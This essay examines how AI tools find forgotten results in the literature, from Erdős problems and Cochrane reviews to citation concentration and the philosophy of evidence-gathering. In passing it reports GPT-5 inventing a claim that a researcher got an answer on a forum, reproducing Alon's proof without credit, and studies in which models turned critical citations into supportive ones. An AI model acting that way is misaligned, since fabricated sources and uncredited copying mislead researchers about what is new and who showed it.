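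An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled #1089, one of the four rediscoveries, though the paper's authors seem not to have known they were answering Erdős. Scientific American credits Google's Gemini with finding the remark, but according to Feng and colleagues, Aletheia produced its own solution and people found the remark afterwards.

The second search also helps show how much the first one missed. GPT-5 found solutions to problems numbered as high as #1079, so the list was at least that long when it searched. Four of the five solutions that Aletheia found in print, and at least two of those that people found afterwards, are for problems with lower numbers. If all six problems were listed as open at the time, GPT-5 found at most 10 of the 16 old solutions now known, a recall of no more than 63%.

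That matters because Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others have started posting failed searches on the website. Sawhney and Sellke call a failed search a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 10% chance that an open problem has a forgotten solution. If a search with a 63% chance of finding that solution fails, the estimate falls to about 4%. This is worth knowing before spending a year on the problem, but it is weak support for a claim to be the first to solve it. Newer models would probably miss fewer solutions.

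Tao has also set up a wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that about 100 problems had moved to "solved" with AI help. Bloom's list had 565 solved problems in August 2026, up from about 420 at the end of October 2025. Both figures mix old solutions with new proofs, and Bloom has added problems since then, so the number of forgotten solutions is certainly smaller.

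### A statistical theorem in another field's terms

Sawhney and Sellke knew which questions they wanted answered. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, another contributor to the GPT-5 report, had an answer and wanted to know what else it might be useful for. He and four colleagues had just proved a theorem about choosing a short list to represent a large set of options. Each option is described by d numbers, none of them negative. A short list is an "α-ratio cover" if, for every option θ in the full set, it contains an option φ with

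θⱼ ≤ αφⱼ for every j from 1 to d.

In other words, some option on the short list is worse than θ by at most a factor of α on every count. The theorem is that a list of at most 2^(8d) options is enough for α = 32 if the set is convex (any blend of two options is also an option) and compact (roughly, it is bounded and includes its edges). With two numbers per option (d = 2), the list needs at most 65,536 options, however large the set is.

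The team needed this for density estimation, which means estimating the probability distribution behind some data. They were choosing among mixtures of d known distributions, which differ only in the weight given to each distribution. If no weight in one mixture is more than 32 times the matching weight in another, the first mixture's density is at most 32 times the second's everywhere. A short list of mixtures can therefore represent all of them.

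Before the team's paper was public, Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the theorem and asked for similar results in geometry and statistics. After eight minutes, GPT-5 returned several results, including one from neither field. Its answer identified a ratio cover as essentially what researchers in multiobjective optimization call an approximate Pareto set. An engineer designing a car, for example, wants it to be both fast and economical, but can't examine every possible compromise. An approximate Pareto set is a short list of designs that includes, for every possible design, one that nearly matches it on both counts. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had laid the foundations of this theory in 2000.

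At first sight the connection looked like a possible hallucination, because their theorem is worded so differently, but on working through the proof, Zhivotovskiy saw that it concerned the same kind of cover. The older result allows much closer matches, within a factor of 1 + ε, and doesn't need the set to be convex. But its list grows with the range of the scores. If every score lies between 1/R and R, the length is at most proportional to

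(log R / ε)^(d−1).

This showed the statisticians what to try next. They extended their own theorem to matches within 1 + ε and proved that, for convex sets, a list with length proportional to

(log(1/ε) / ε)^(d−1)

is enough. R has disappeared. With two objectives and a tolerance of 10%, and leaving out constant factors, the older formula gives about 69 when R is 1,000 and 138 when R is a million. The new one gives 23 in both cases.

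Zhivotovskiy thinks that finding this link would otherwise have required luck and asking several experts. Statisticians have little reason to read about Pareto sets, just as Raynaud's specialists had little reason to read about fish oil before Swanson connected the two. But Swanson started with an open medical question and his answer had to be tested in a trial, while Zhivotovskiy could confirm the match by reading one proof.

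Models have since used ideas from distant fields to solve problems themselves. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous 1946 conjecture about points a fixed distance apart. According to Quanta Magazine, it used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The model made a connection between two fields that specialists had missed, but a literature search couldn't have found the proof because it didn't exist yet. Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

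### Studies missing from Cochrane reviews

Medical reviewers have to confirm a find by adding the new studies to a meta-analysis and checking whether the result changes. Cao, Arora and colleagues did this in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) with otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen studies and extract their data. They used it to repeat and update the 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane database. The original reviews contained 64 eligible studies, and otto-SR counted 114. With otto-SR's studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significance.

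Updating a review is supposed to add studies that appeared after the original search, so an additional study isn't necessarily one that the authors missed. Cao and colleagues found a median of two studies per review that the authors had probably overlooked. Some of those may be disputable, since reviewers can disagree about whether a study meets the criteria.

A change in statistical significance can also sound more dramatic than it is. Suppose a treatment appears to reduce deaths by 20%, a risk ratio of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.03. The result isn't significant because the interval includes 1. If 78% more data arrive (the increase from 64 studies to 114, if the studies are of similar size) and the estimate stays at 0.80, the interval narrows to between 0.66 and 0.97. The result becomes significant, although the treatment looks no more effective than before. The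 firmer evidence is useful to a doctor who was waiting for it, but it doesn't mean that the original review was misleading.

### New results that were not new

Language models that can find old solutions don't always find them before someone announces a new one. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős problem #333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved a previously unsolved Erdős problem entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had "fallen for this twice", and asked the site's members to put more effort into literature searches.

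Aletheia had found the published solution to #333 during its run earlier that month, but DeepMind hadn't yet released the results when Barreto and Price, using GPT-5.2, were about to announce a solution as a discovery. They had concentrated on getting GPT-5.2 to attempt a proof. They had noticed that it made little progress if told that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was.

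The other well-documented case, also from the GPT-5 report, involves two experienced computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. Their question came from coding theory but can be stated in terms of graphs. Given n points, a clique is any group of two or more of them together with every line between them. A test graph on the same n points catches a clique if the two have an odd number of lines in common. The question is how many test graphs are needed to catch every clique.

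One graph is enough for three points. The full triangle shares one line with each pair of points and three lines with the clique of all three, and both numbers are odd. Four points need more than one graph. A single graph would have to contain all six lines to share an odd number with every pair, but it would then share six lines, an even number, with the clique of all four points.

Choosing test graphs at random shows that about n are enough. Guruswami and Gopalan asked GPT-5 whether fewer would do. At first it kept answering that n were needed, giving a series of faulty arguments and a false claim that one of them had asked the question on an internet forum and received that answer. When they challenged one of the arguments, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2, rounded down, are needed. The two researchers then found, without GPT-5's help, a construction showing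 that this number is always enough.

The researchers had been curious about the question for years and were very excited, but then they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result online nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to Alon's. The model had apparently reproduced it from its training data without citing him. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro only whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the correct answer and named Alon's paper.

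Guruswami and Gopalan's proof was correct, so it gave them no reason to keep looking. Checking a proof, even with software, can't show whether it is new. Feng and colleagues call the danger "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning for its rediscovered solutions and saw no sign of copying, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out something the model absorbed during training. One of those solutions, to #397, was nearly identical to a 2012 selection-test problem for China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

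### How often the searches succeed

The GPT-5 report is a collection of case studies chosen to show what the model can do, and many of its authors work for the company that sells the model. To its credit, it includes the clique problem, but it doesn't report how many other researchers gave GPT-5 a new theorem and got back only results they already knew. Without that number, the Pareto example shows that such connections can happen, but doesn't show that a researcher should expect one.

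Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Tao has similarly complained that positive results go viral while negative ones rarely get published. The Decoder reports that a database of successful and failed AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1–2% in early 2026, with most of the successes on easier problems.

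The two searches of Bloom's list are better evidence because they covered every open problem. GPT-5 found solutions to ten of nearly 700 problems, also between 1% and 2%. Most of the others probably have no published solution, so they shouldn't all be counted as failures of the search. Erdős problems are also unusually well suited to this kind of search. Each is a precise statement, whereas a researcher with a half-formed idea has nothing so exact to give the program. Many are also obscure enough that a solution could go unnoticed, and Bloom had already collected them in one place.

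### Papers that could have helped

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether search programs could find papers that would help a researcher starting a project. They recruited 184 computer scientists who had led 207 recently published projects. For each project, a language model drafted questions as they might have stood at the start, before anyone knew the answers, and the lead researcher corrected them. The researcher then reviewed a set of candidate papers and marked those whose ideas had helped or could have helped, including papers they hadn't known about at the time. The search programs received only the question and had to find the marked papers among about 191,000 available before the project was published.

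The best embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, put 48% of the marked papers in its top 20, and the best search agent, which used a language model to write its own queries, put 42%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agent, because it searched with a different embedding model, Gemini Embedding 2, which scores about 44% on its own. Kim and colleagues had also used the Qwen model to help choose which uncited papers to show the researchers, who could mark only what they saw. That gives the Qwen model an advantage on questions about particular subfields, where 44% of the marked papers were ones the finished project hadn't cited. On the projects' main questions, where nearly all of the marked papers had been cited, the agent and the Qwen model both found 37%.

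The agents also ran on GPT-4.1 and o3, which were old models by October 2026. Kim and colleagues chose them because their training ended before any of the projects were published. An agent using Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51%, but it may have seen the finished papers, including their reference lists, in training. That could have raised its score, since another recent model's score on the main questions rose from 39% to 50% when the researchers gave it the title and abstract of the finished paper.

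The GPT-4.1 agent came across only 46% of the marked papers during its search, so better reading wouldn't have helped much. Letting it read more than the abstracts barely changed its results. Similarity to the question was a poor guide to which papers the researchers valued, because the related papers they rejected were at least as similar as the ones they marked. Jung and colleagues found the same difficulty with ideas borrowed from other fields, where a language model could recognize useful papers that most retrieval methods ranked low.

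*ScholarCatalyst* also provides evidence of how much people miss. For each subfield question, researchers marked an average of two to three papers that their finished project hadn't cited. About half of all the marked papers came from outside the project's own subject area, though usually from another part of computer science, which made up most of the collection. The researchers may have already known some of the uncited papers. Others may look helpful only in hindsight, and opinions differ about which ones do. In a small check on one project, co-authors picked out only 43–60% of the papers that the first author had marked.

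### Programs and experts on the same question

The most direct way to find out what people miss is to have an expert and a program search the literature on the same topic. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) did this for eight new research projects in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on it chose up to 50 of the most important papers, which came to 194 in total. Other students, who didn't know the projects, gave three AI models from mid-2025 a short description and asked each for up to 50 papers. The experts then judged the models' suggestions.

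| | Papers suggested | Also on the expert's list | Relevant but not on the list | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 118 | 84 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 119 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 11 | 157 | 157 |

Hell and colleagues report an overlap of less than 6% between human and AI choices, measured as a share of both lists combined. The models found 6–9% of the papers on the experts' lists. Both figures understate the overlap, because a paper counted as a match only if the expert and the model had also put it in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited".

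Each model suggested well over 100 relevant papers that weren't on the experts' lists, but the experts may have read many of them and left them out. They had been asked to choose the most important papers from everything they found, and they listed an average of only 24 per project. To find out which papers the experts had missed, the researchers would have needed to ask them which of the suggestions they had already seen.

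For one project, on massive fields in the early universe, the team repeated the test with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 in July 2026. About two-thirds of the older models' new suggestions had contained an error such as a wrong author or title, and another 3% were papers that didn't exist. The newer model made no such mistakes in 44 suggestions, but it still found only four of the expert's 14 papers. The expert had included basic work on field theory from outside cosmology, while both ChatGPT models suggested papers that closely matched the wording of the description.

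The result of a comparison can also depend on library access. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find every article containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz had published a review of the subject based on 102 such articles. The best tool found 42 of them, and all five together found 57. When the researchers logged in through their university library, the number found by Codex rose from 42 to 82, and the number found by Claude Code rose from 15 to 79.

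The obstacles were mainly in getting access to the text, not in understanding the subject. Before it had the library login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals because the society's website blocked it, even though the articles become free to read after a year. Many older articles in the magazine *Weather* exist online only as scanned images, so no program could search their text for the phrase. One of the four most important articles on the Spanish plume appeared in *Weather* in 1998, and none of the tools reported finding it without the library login.

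Neither study gave the person and the program the same amount of time. The experts in the physics study had no common time limit, and the Spanish plume review was finished before the test began. Both studies also used the human list as the standard. In the Spanish plume test, a relevant article that the expert had missed could not count in a tool's favor, and in the physics study it counted only if the same expert accepted it. A fairer test would give both sides the same library access and hours, then have a second expert judge the combined results without knowing which side had found each article.

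## What a wider search costs

A program can search the literature of a field its user has never read, but someone still has to judge what it finds. As finding papers takes less effort, judging them becomes a larger share of the work. Searching more records means more papers to judge, even when the number of relevant ones hardly changes.

### More papers to judge

A screener's sensitivity is the share of relevant records it accepts, and its specificity is the share of irrelevant records it rejects. The system that repeated the Cochrane reviews, otto-SR, had a reported sensitivity of 96.7% and a reported specificity of 97.9%. If a program with those rates screens 10,000 records, 50 of them relevant, it accepts about 48 relevant records (50 × 0.967) and about 209 irrelevant ones (9,950 × 0.021). Its precision, the share of accepted records that are relevant, is 48/257, or 19%.

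Now suppose the researcher searches ten times as many records, which contain only five more relevant papers. The last column is based on 30 seconds to check each accepted record.

| Records screened | Relevant | Accepted correctly | Accepted wrongly | Precision | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 48 | 209 | 19% | 2 hours |
| 100,000 | 55 | 53 | 2,099 | 2.5% | 18 hours |

The program is as accurate as before, but only one in 40 of the records it accepts is now relevant. The wider search added about five relevant papers and nearly 1,900 false hits, so each extra relevant paper takes more than three hours of checking. To keep precision at 19%, the program would need a specificity of almost 99.8%. Screening the accepted records again won't help much if misleading abstracts caused the mistakes, and giving the program the full texts uses many more tokens.

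In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) describe a real review of methods for automating literature reviews. Their search returned 42,981 records. They tested combinations of language models on a sample and chose the most precise one that found every relevant record in it. This combination cut the screening work by about 90%, but people still had to check 4,165 records, 2,398 of them irrelevant. In the sample, accepting 98% recall instead of 100% would have raised precision from 27.5% to 41%.

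Even the cautious setting probably missed some relevant papers. The researchers checked a random sample of 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two that were relevant. At that rate, the models rejected about 150 relevant records, and recall was about 93%. Because this estimate is based on only two records, the true number of relevant records rejected could be anywhere from about 20 to more than 500.

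Models did worse at extracting information from the accepted papers. The best of 22 models with downloadable weights gave the correct publication year 97% of the time. But none of them recovered more than about 30% of the evidence the researchers had recorded about each paper's results, or 25% of the evidence about its limitations. The most precise models extracted mostly accurate statements but left out most of the evidence, so a person relying on such an extract could miss most of a paper's limitations even if everything in the extract was true. Commercial models might do better, but the researchers didn't test them on results or limitations.

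### Judging work from another field

Specialists can often guess missing limitations, so the omission does them less harm. Suppose a search finds 20 studies, ten sound and ten weak. A specialist who judges 90% of each kind correctly accepts nine sound studies and one weak one. An outsider who judges 60% correctly accepts six sound studies and four weak ones. If a wider search finds 40 studies, half of them sound, the outsider accepts 12 sound studies and eight weak ones, so 40% of the studies they rely on are still weak.

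Readers from outside a field have to rely on cues such as how well a paper is written, and that cue is becoming less useful. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, using statistical signs in the abstracts to identify those probably written with a language model's help. More complex writing went with a lower chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among the AI-assisted papers, but a higher chance among the rest. They worry that editors and reviewers will instead rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which a reader from another field may not know either.

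Familiar words can mislead an outsider too. In literature search, precision is the share of retrieved papers that are relevant, but in statistics it usually means how little an estimate varies from sample to sample. A statistician who reads that a new search method "improves precision" may misunderstand the claim without thinking to look up the term.

A language model's explanation helps when the reader can check it against something they already understand. When GPT-5 translated and explained a German proof for Sawhney and Sellke, they could check the mathematics themselves. A reader can also check what "precision" means by looking at the paper's formula. An explanation helps less when it is another judgment, such as that a sample is large enough by the field's standards. A reader who couldn't judge the paper can't judge that statement either, so they have to trust the model instead of the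 paper. If the model points to a published critique, the reader can at least read it.

Models may also understate disagreement. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models choose papers to cite and write replacements. Another model classified 19% of the original citations as critical, meaning that they contradicted the cited work or presented it as a rival, but only 11–17% of the replacements. The models replaced 12–31% of the critical sentences with supportive ones. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference.

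The models often cited different papers from those the authors cited, so the experiment doesn't show that the models misreported anyone's findings. But someone who learns about a field from such prose may not learn enough about who disagrees with whom.

An easy way to check a summary is to ask for it again. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, put ten questions about research metrics to Asta's report-writing tool twice, four days apart. The tool's references changed noticeably between the two runs. They also didn't match the papers it had retrieved. One report cited 40 papers although the tool had listed only 30 as relevant, perhaps because it can also cite papers mentioned in the passages it quotes. A reader who gets different references the second time knows that the first set was only a selection, but not whether it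 was a good one.

Checking a search tool's coverage thoroughly can take up much of the time the tool saves. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise users to go through the tool's search record to see where publishers blocked it, and to search separately for older work, which the tools they tested found less often.

### Stopping at the summary

A researcher may skip this checking. A fluent summary arrives within minutes and looks complete, so it may satisfy someone who would otherwise have kept reading.

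Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested how people learn from such summaries in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants usually learned about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, using either a language model or ordinary web search for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice to a friend (Melumad, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, 2025).

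People who used a language model felt they had learned less, and put less effort into the advice they wrote, than people who used web search. Their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes one experiment in which 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had learned found this advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

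To rule out the possibility that the language model had simply given people less information, Melumad and Yun ran an experiment in which both groups saw the same facts, and the difference remained. It also remained when everyone used Google and some saw its AI summary instead of the usual links. In another experiment, the language model provided live web links with its answers. Participants still learned less than people using ordinary search, because they had little motivation to explore the sources once they had the summary.

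This looks like satisficing, but if both groups had wanted to feel equally well informed, the language model users should have kept asking questions until they did. They could have continued, yet they stopped and reported feeling that they had learned less. Perhaps the summary lowered their aspiration level, or perhaps they only wanted enough material to write something. The experiments didn't measure what standard participants had in mind.

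Other research on students supports this. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites an experiment in which people researching a question with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people using a search engine, but seemed to engage with the subject less deeply. The effect on professional researchers is less clear. They have more at stake than someone writing gardening tips, and they know that a summary can't replace a paper they intend to build on, but they may be less careful with the many papers they cite only in passing.

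Outside the laboratory, language models may encourage people to explore more. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday web use and found signs that people who used language models explored more. This is compatible with the laboratory finding, since someone can look into more subjects while learning less about each.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists are moving into unfamiliar fields more often. The study followed the publications of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% published in at least one field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. The share of references to work outside a paper's own field also rose.

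One way to judge work in a new field is to find a co-author who knows the field. Scientists in general did this more after 2022, as their collaborators came from a wider range of fields. But among authors whose papers showed strong signs of AI-assisted writing, the range of fields they published in depended less on their collaborators' range of fields, and this link weakened further after 2022. This would be consistent with some of them asking a language model what they would once have asked a colleague. But these authors were already more adventurous before ChatGPT, and signs of AI in someone's writing don't show how they searched or whom they asked. Zheng and colleagues also didn't measure how well scientists understood the fields they entered.

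### Whether science as a whole narrows

Even if wider searching helps each researcher, it could lead all of them to the same papers. In 2008, the sociologist James Evans argued that online access had already had a similar effect. As journals put more of their back issues online, researchers cited newer papers and concentrated their citations on fewer of them. He suggested that searching takes people quickly to the papers others already consider important, whereas people browsing printed journals also come across less related work.

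Vincent Larivière and colleagues replied that citations across the whole literature had become less concentrated over the twentieth century and had continued to do so in the online era. Both findings could be right, because Evans compared journals by how much they had put online, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend. Online access may have narrowed citation while other changes broadened it more. Still, their finding makes it hard to argue that search engines had left scientists as a whole drawing on a narrower set of papers.

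*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Evans co-wrote, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The researchers used a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but their papers covered a narrower range of topics. To measure this, the researchers represented each paper as a vector and compared the spread of equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI. The spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers citing the same non-AI paper.

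These results are weak evidence about literature search, because the AI was mostly a research method, such as a neural network for analyzing data. Hao and colleagues found that AI was most common in areas with plenty of data, which seems to explain much of the concentration. A search tool doesn't need large datasets in the same way. They also couldn't establish that AI caused the narrowing, though they did show that a tool can be good for each scientist's career while scientists as a group cover less ground.

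Papers are also starting to resemble each other more. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) compared more than 26,000 papers from eight fields with samples of recent work. They kept the samples the same size so that the growth of the literature couldn't affect the result. Between 2015 and 2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text closely resembled a passage in the sample. By 2025 this had risen to 1.34%. One paper cited the other in only about 5% of the matching pairs, and pairs with no citation accounted for nearly all the increase.

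Some authors may be repeating work that a wider search could have found. Others may have phrased a routine point the same way, perhaps with help from the same language model. The best estimate for the start of the rise is 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so language models can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether language models favor famous papers

Language models that recommend papers could concentrate citations further by favoring work that is already famous. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references generated by ten models. The real ones had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields concerned. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models also usually chose papers with more citations than those the human authors had chosen, especially to support a claim. One model's choices had about 4.5 times as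 many citations as the human authors' choices.

Liu and colleagues found that models tend to choose older papers, while earlier experiments summarized in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found that they tend to choose more recent ones.

In Liu and colleagues' data, 7–10% of human citations were to the author's own work or a direct collaborator's, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' citations. The models may therefore suggest papers that an author's colleagues wouldn't mention, although the author may already know the famous ones.

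Researchers who use these tools don't seem to cite more famous work as a result. Kusumegi and colleagues studied which arXiv papers people opened after Microsoft added a language model to Bing in February 2023. Compared with people arriving from Google, Bing users began opening more books and slightly newer and less-cited papers. Authors who started using language models for writing also began citing work that was slightly newer and, if anything, a little less well known.

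The most likely reason for the difference is that a model naming papers from memory tends to name those that appeared most often in its training data, while a search engine can return an obscure paper that matches the question. With a search engine, the researcher also chooses what to open and cite. But Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before agents that search and write a full report were common. The model makes more of these choices when researchers use such agents.

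### The same ranking for everyone

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested how models choose among papers they have already been given. They took 120 papers on a machine-learning technique, replaced the authors' names with invented ones and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from three companies each received random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten per set. Every paper therefore had the same chance of being seen, and fame could have little influence.

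The models still favored the same papers. The 12 most popular papers received 23–30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. Models from different companies had largely similar preferences, favoring core methods and theory over applied work. Even the best mixture of models kept about 55% of the extra concentration. Eight human experts who chose from some of the same sets showed no detectable shared preference.

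This doesn't show that the models chose badly, because the experts' choices are a poor standard of quality. One expert did most of the human work, and the experts' choices were so inconsistent that they looked random. The test also covered only one topic. In early trials without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favoritism. Shared preferences matter most when a tool searches widely and then shows everyone a short list.

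Suppose ten researchers are working on a question with 200 relevant papers, and each reads 20. Together they will read about 130 different papers if each chooses independently at random, but only 20 if they all read the top 20 from the same ranking. If a wider search adds 200 relevant papers from another field, the researchers choosing at random will together read about 160, while those using the ranking will still read only 20. Those 20 may be better papers, and real researchers' lists would overlap less because they ask different questions. The variation in Asta's references for the same question would also spread attention a little, although it makes a search harder to repeat.

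A shared tool also changes the chance that a whole field misses an important paper. Ten specialists who each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a paper, as in the earlier example, will almost never all miss it. If all ten instead rely on one program with an 80% chance of finding it, each is more likely to see the paper, but the chance that they all miss it rises to 20%. If the paper is in a field that none of them would have searched, the program lowers that chance from 100% to 20%.

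## Whether a researcher ought to keep searching

Two researchers with the same question can reasonably search for different lengths of time, because the value of another paper depends on what each would do with it. Decision theorists have worked out when new evidence is worth having. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a duty to look for it, and about whether it is ever rational to settle for less than the best when getting the best would take no more effort.

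### What free evidence is worth

In 1931 the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson gave the example of a card drawn from an ordinary pack and laid face down. Twelve of the 52 cards are jacks, queens or kings, so the chance that this is one of them is 3/13, or about 23%. An observer then notices a mark on the back and remembers that only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king. Both figures are correct for the evidence behind them, and the puzzle, which A. J. Ayer also raised in 1957, is why 20% is the better one to bet on. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the history of the answer, which is that people who use more evidence can expect to make better decisions. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, after Hosiasson, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had produced similar arguments.

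Suppose a researcher has to choose one of several actions without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of hypothesis i, and let uᵢⱼ be the value of action j if that hypothesis is true. A researcher who chooses now can expect

V(now) = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ.

A researcher who searches first will get one of several possible results, E₁, E₂ and so on, revise the probabilities, and then take whichever action looks best. On average, this researcher can expect

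V(search) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ|Eₖ)uᵢⱼ.

Whatever the search finds, the researcher can still do what they would have done without it. Someone who always did that would get V(now) on average. A researcher who switches only when another action looks better can't expect to do worse than V(now), and will expect to do better if at least one possible result would make them switch.

Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that a new method is sound. Adopting it gains 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it isn't, and doing without it is worth 0. Adopting the method is therefore worth

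0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the researcher could find out for certain whether the method was sound, they would adopt it only if it was, which is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. Certainty would therefore add 4. A search with a 10% chance of settling the matter, whether or not the method is sound, adds a tenth of that, or 0.4. The search isn't worth doing if the effort it takes subtracts 1, but it is well worth doing if the effort subtracts only 0.01.

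All of that 0.4 comes from the chance of learning that the method is unsound. The researcher should adopt it as long as their confidence is above two-thirds, so proof that it works would not change a decision they had already made. A search that could find only support would add nothing. People who have nearly made up their minds should therefore look for criticism, and searching only with favorable keywords is of little use even when the tool is free.

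Good's proof assumes that gathering evidence takes no time, effort or money, that looking for it doesn't change the options, and that the researcher will revise the probabilities correctly and act on them. The last assumption is the hardest to meet in an unfamiliar field. Suppose critics there attack even good methods, so a search finds a published criticism 50% of the time if the method is unsound and 40% if it is sound. Finding one should lower the researcher's confidence only from 80% to about 76%, which is still high enough to adopt the method. An outsider who drops the method whenever a criticism appears has an expected value of only 2.8 from searching first, compared with 4 from not searching.

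The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a particular search will help, since even a careful reader will sometimes find misleading evidence and abandon a sound method. It applies to evidence the researcher already has, too. Good treated consulting one's own records as another observation, so it makes sense to read papers already saved before deciding, if reading them takes almost no time or effort.

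### Whether there is a duty to look

Good's theorem is advice for people who want to decide well. W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician and philosopher, thought people were obliged to gather evidence for what they believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, he thought someone could violate this obligation by "purposely avoiding the reading of books".

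Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 that people have a duty to seek more evidence. Flores and Woodard explain in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* that Hall and Johnson derived this duty from a more basic duty to believe truths. More evidence usually improves people's chances of believing what is true, so anyone with the basic duty would seem to have a reason to look for it. But nearly every belief could be a little more certain, and a researcher who kept checking all of them would never finish a paper. Flores and Woodard consider this version of the duty implausibly strong, though they also think people can have a duty to gather evidence.

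Richard Feldman, by contrast, argued in 2000 that whether to gather more evidence is a moral or practical question and has no bearing on whether a belief is justified now. In *Evidentialism* (1985), Feldman and Conee had argued that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the believer has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* explains that this means evidence the person in some sense has in mind, so a downloaded paper that nobody has opened doesn't count.

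The two views differ on Mary Tai, who published the trapezoidal rule as a new method. For Feldman, what she knew could have justified her belief that it was new, even if it was careless not to ask a mathematician. Someone who believes in a duty to gather evidence could say she went wrong as an inquirer, not just in how she managed her career.

Flores and Woodard argue that people often make the second kind of criticism and are right to. When we call someone closed-minded for reading only one side, we mean that they are reasoning badly, even if the habit does no harm. They also doubt that Feldman can draw a sharp line between evidence people have and evidence they could easily get. Remembering a half-forgotten result can take more effort than looking one up. A search tool that answers in seconds makes the line even harder to draw but doesn't remove it, because a person can't respond to a finding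 they haven't seen.

*Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* keeps Feldman and Conee's account of justification but adds a separate duty to acquire evidence. *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) starts from the stronger claim that evidence a person ought to have had can make their belief unjustified. Supporters of that claim often cite cases Gilbert Harman described in 1973. In one, a woman reads a true report of an assassination and doesn't know that everyone around her has since seen false denials. Harman thought she doesn't know about the assassination, even though her belief is true. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, points out that Harman took such evidence to undermine her knowledge but not her justification, so his cases don't support the stronger claim.

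For many decisions about searching, it makes little difference whether the duty to search is called moral or epistemic. The Johns Hopkins investigators had a duty to look for evidence that hexamethonium was dangerous because they were about to give it to healthy volunteers, and Feldman could call that duty moral without making it any weaker. The distinction matters more when nothing practical is at stake, as when a historian is merely curious about a date. Feldman seems right that this historian may stop searching, provided they are no more confident than the evidence allows.

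### When searching gets in the way of knowing

A duty to search can also conflict with other things a good thinker may do. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" means "to do with inquiry"), Friedman (2020) imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. Someone standing there could learn a vast amount from the people and traffic nearby, but would lose count by stopping to learn it.

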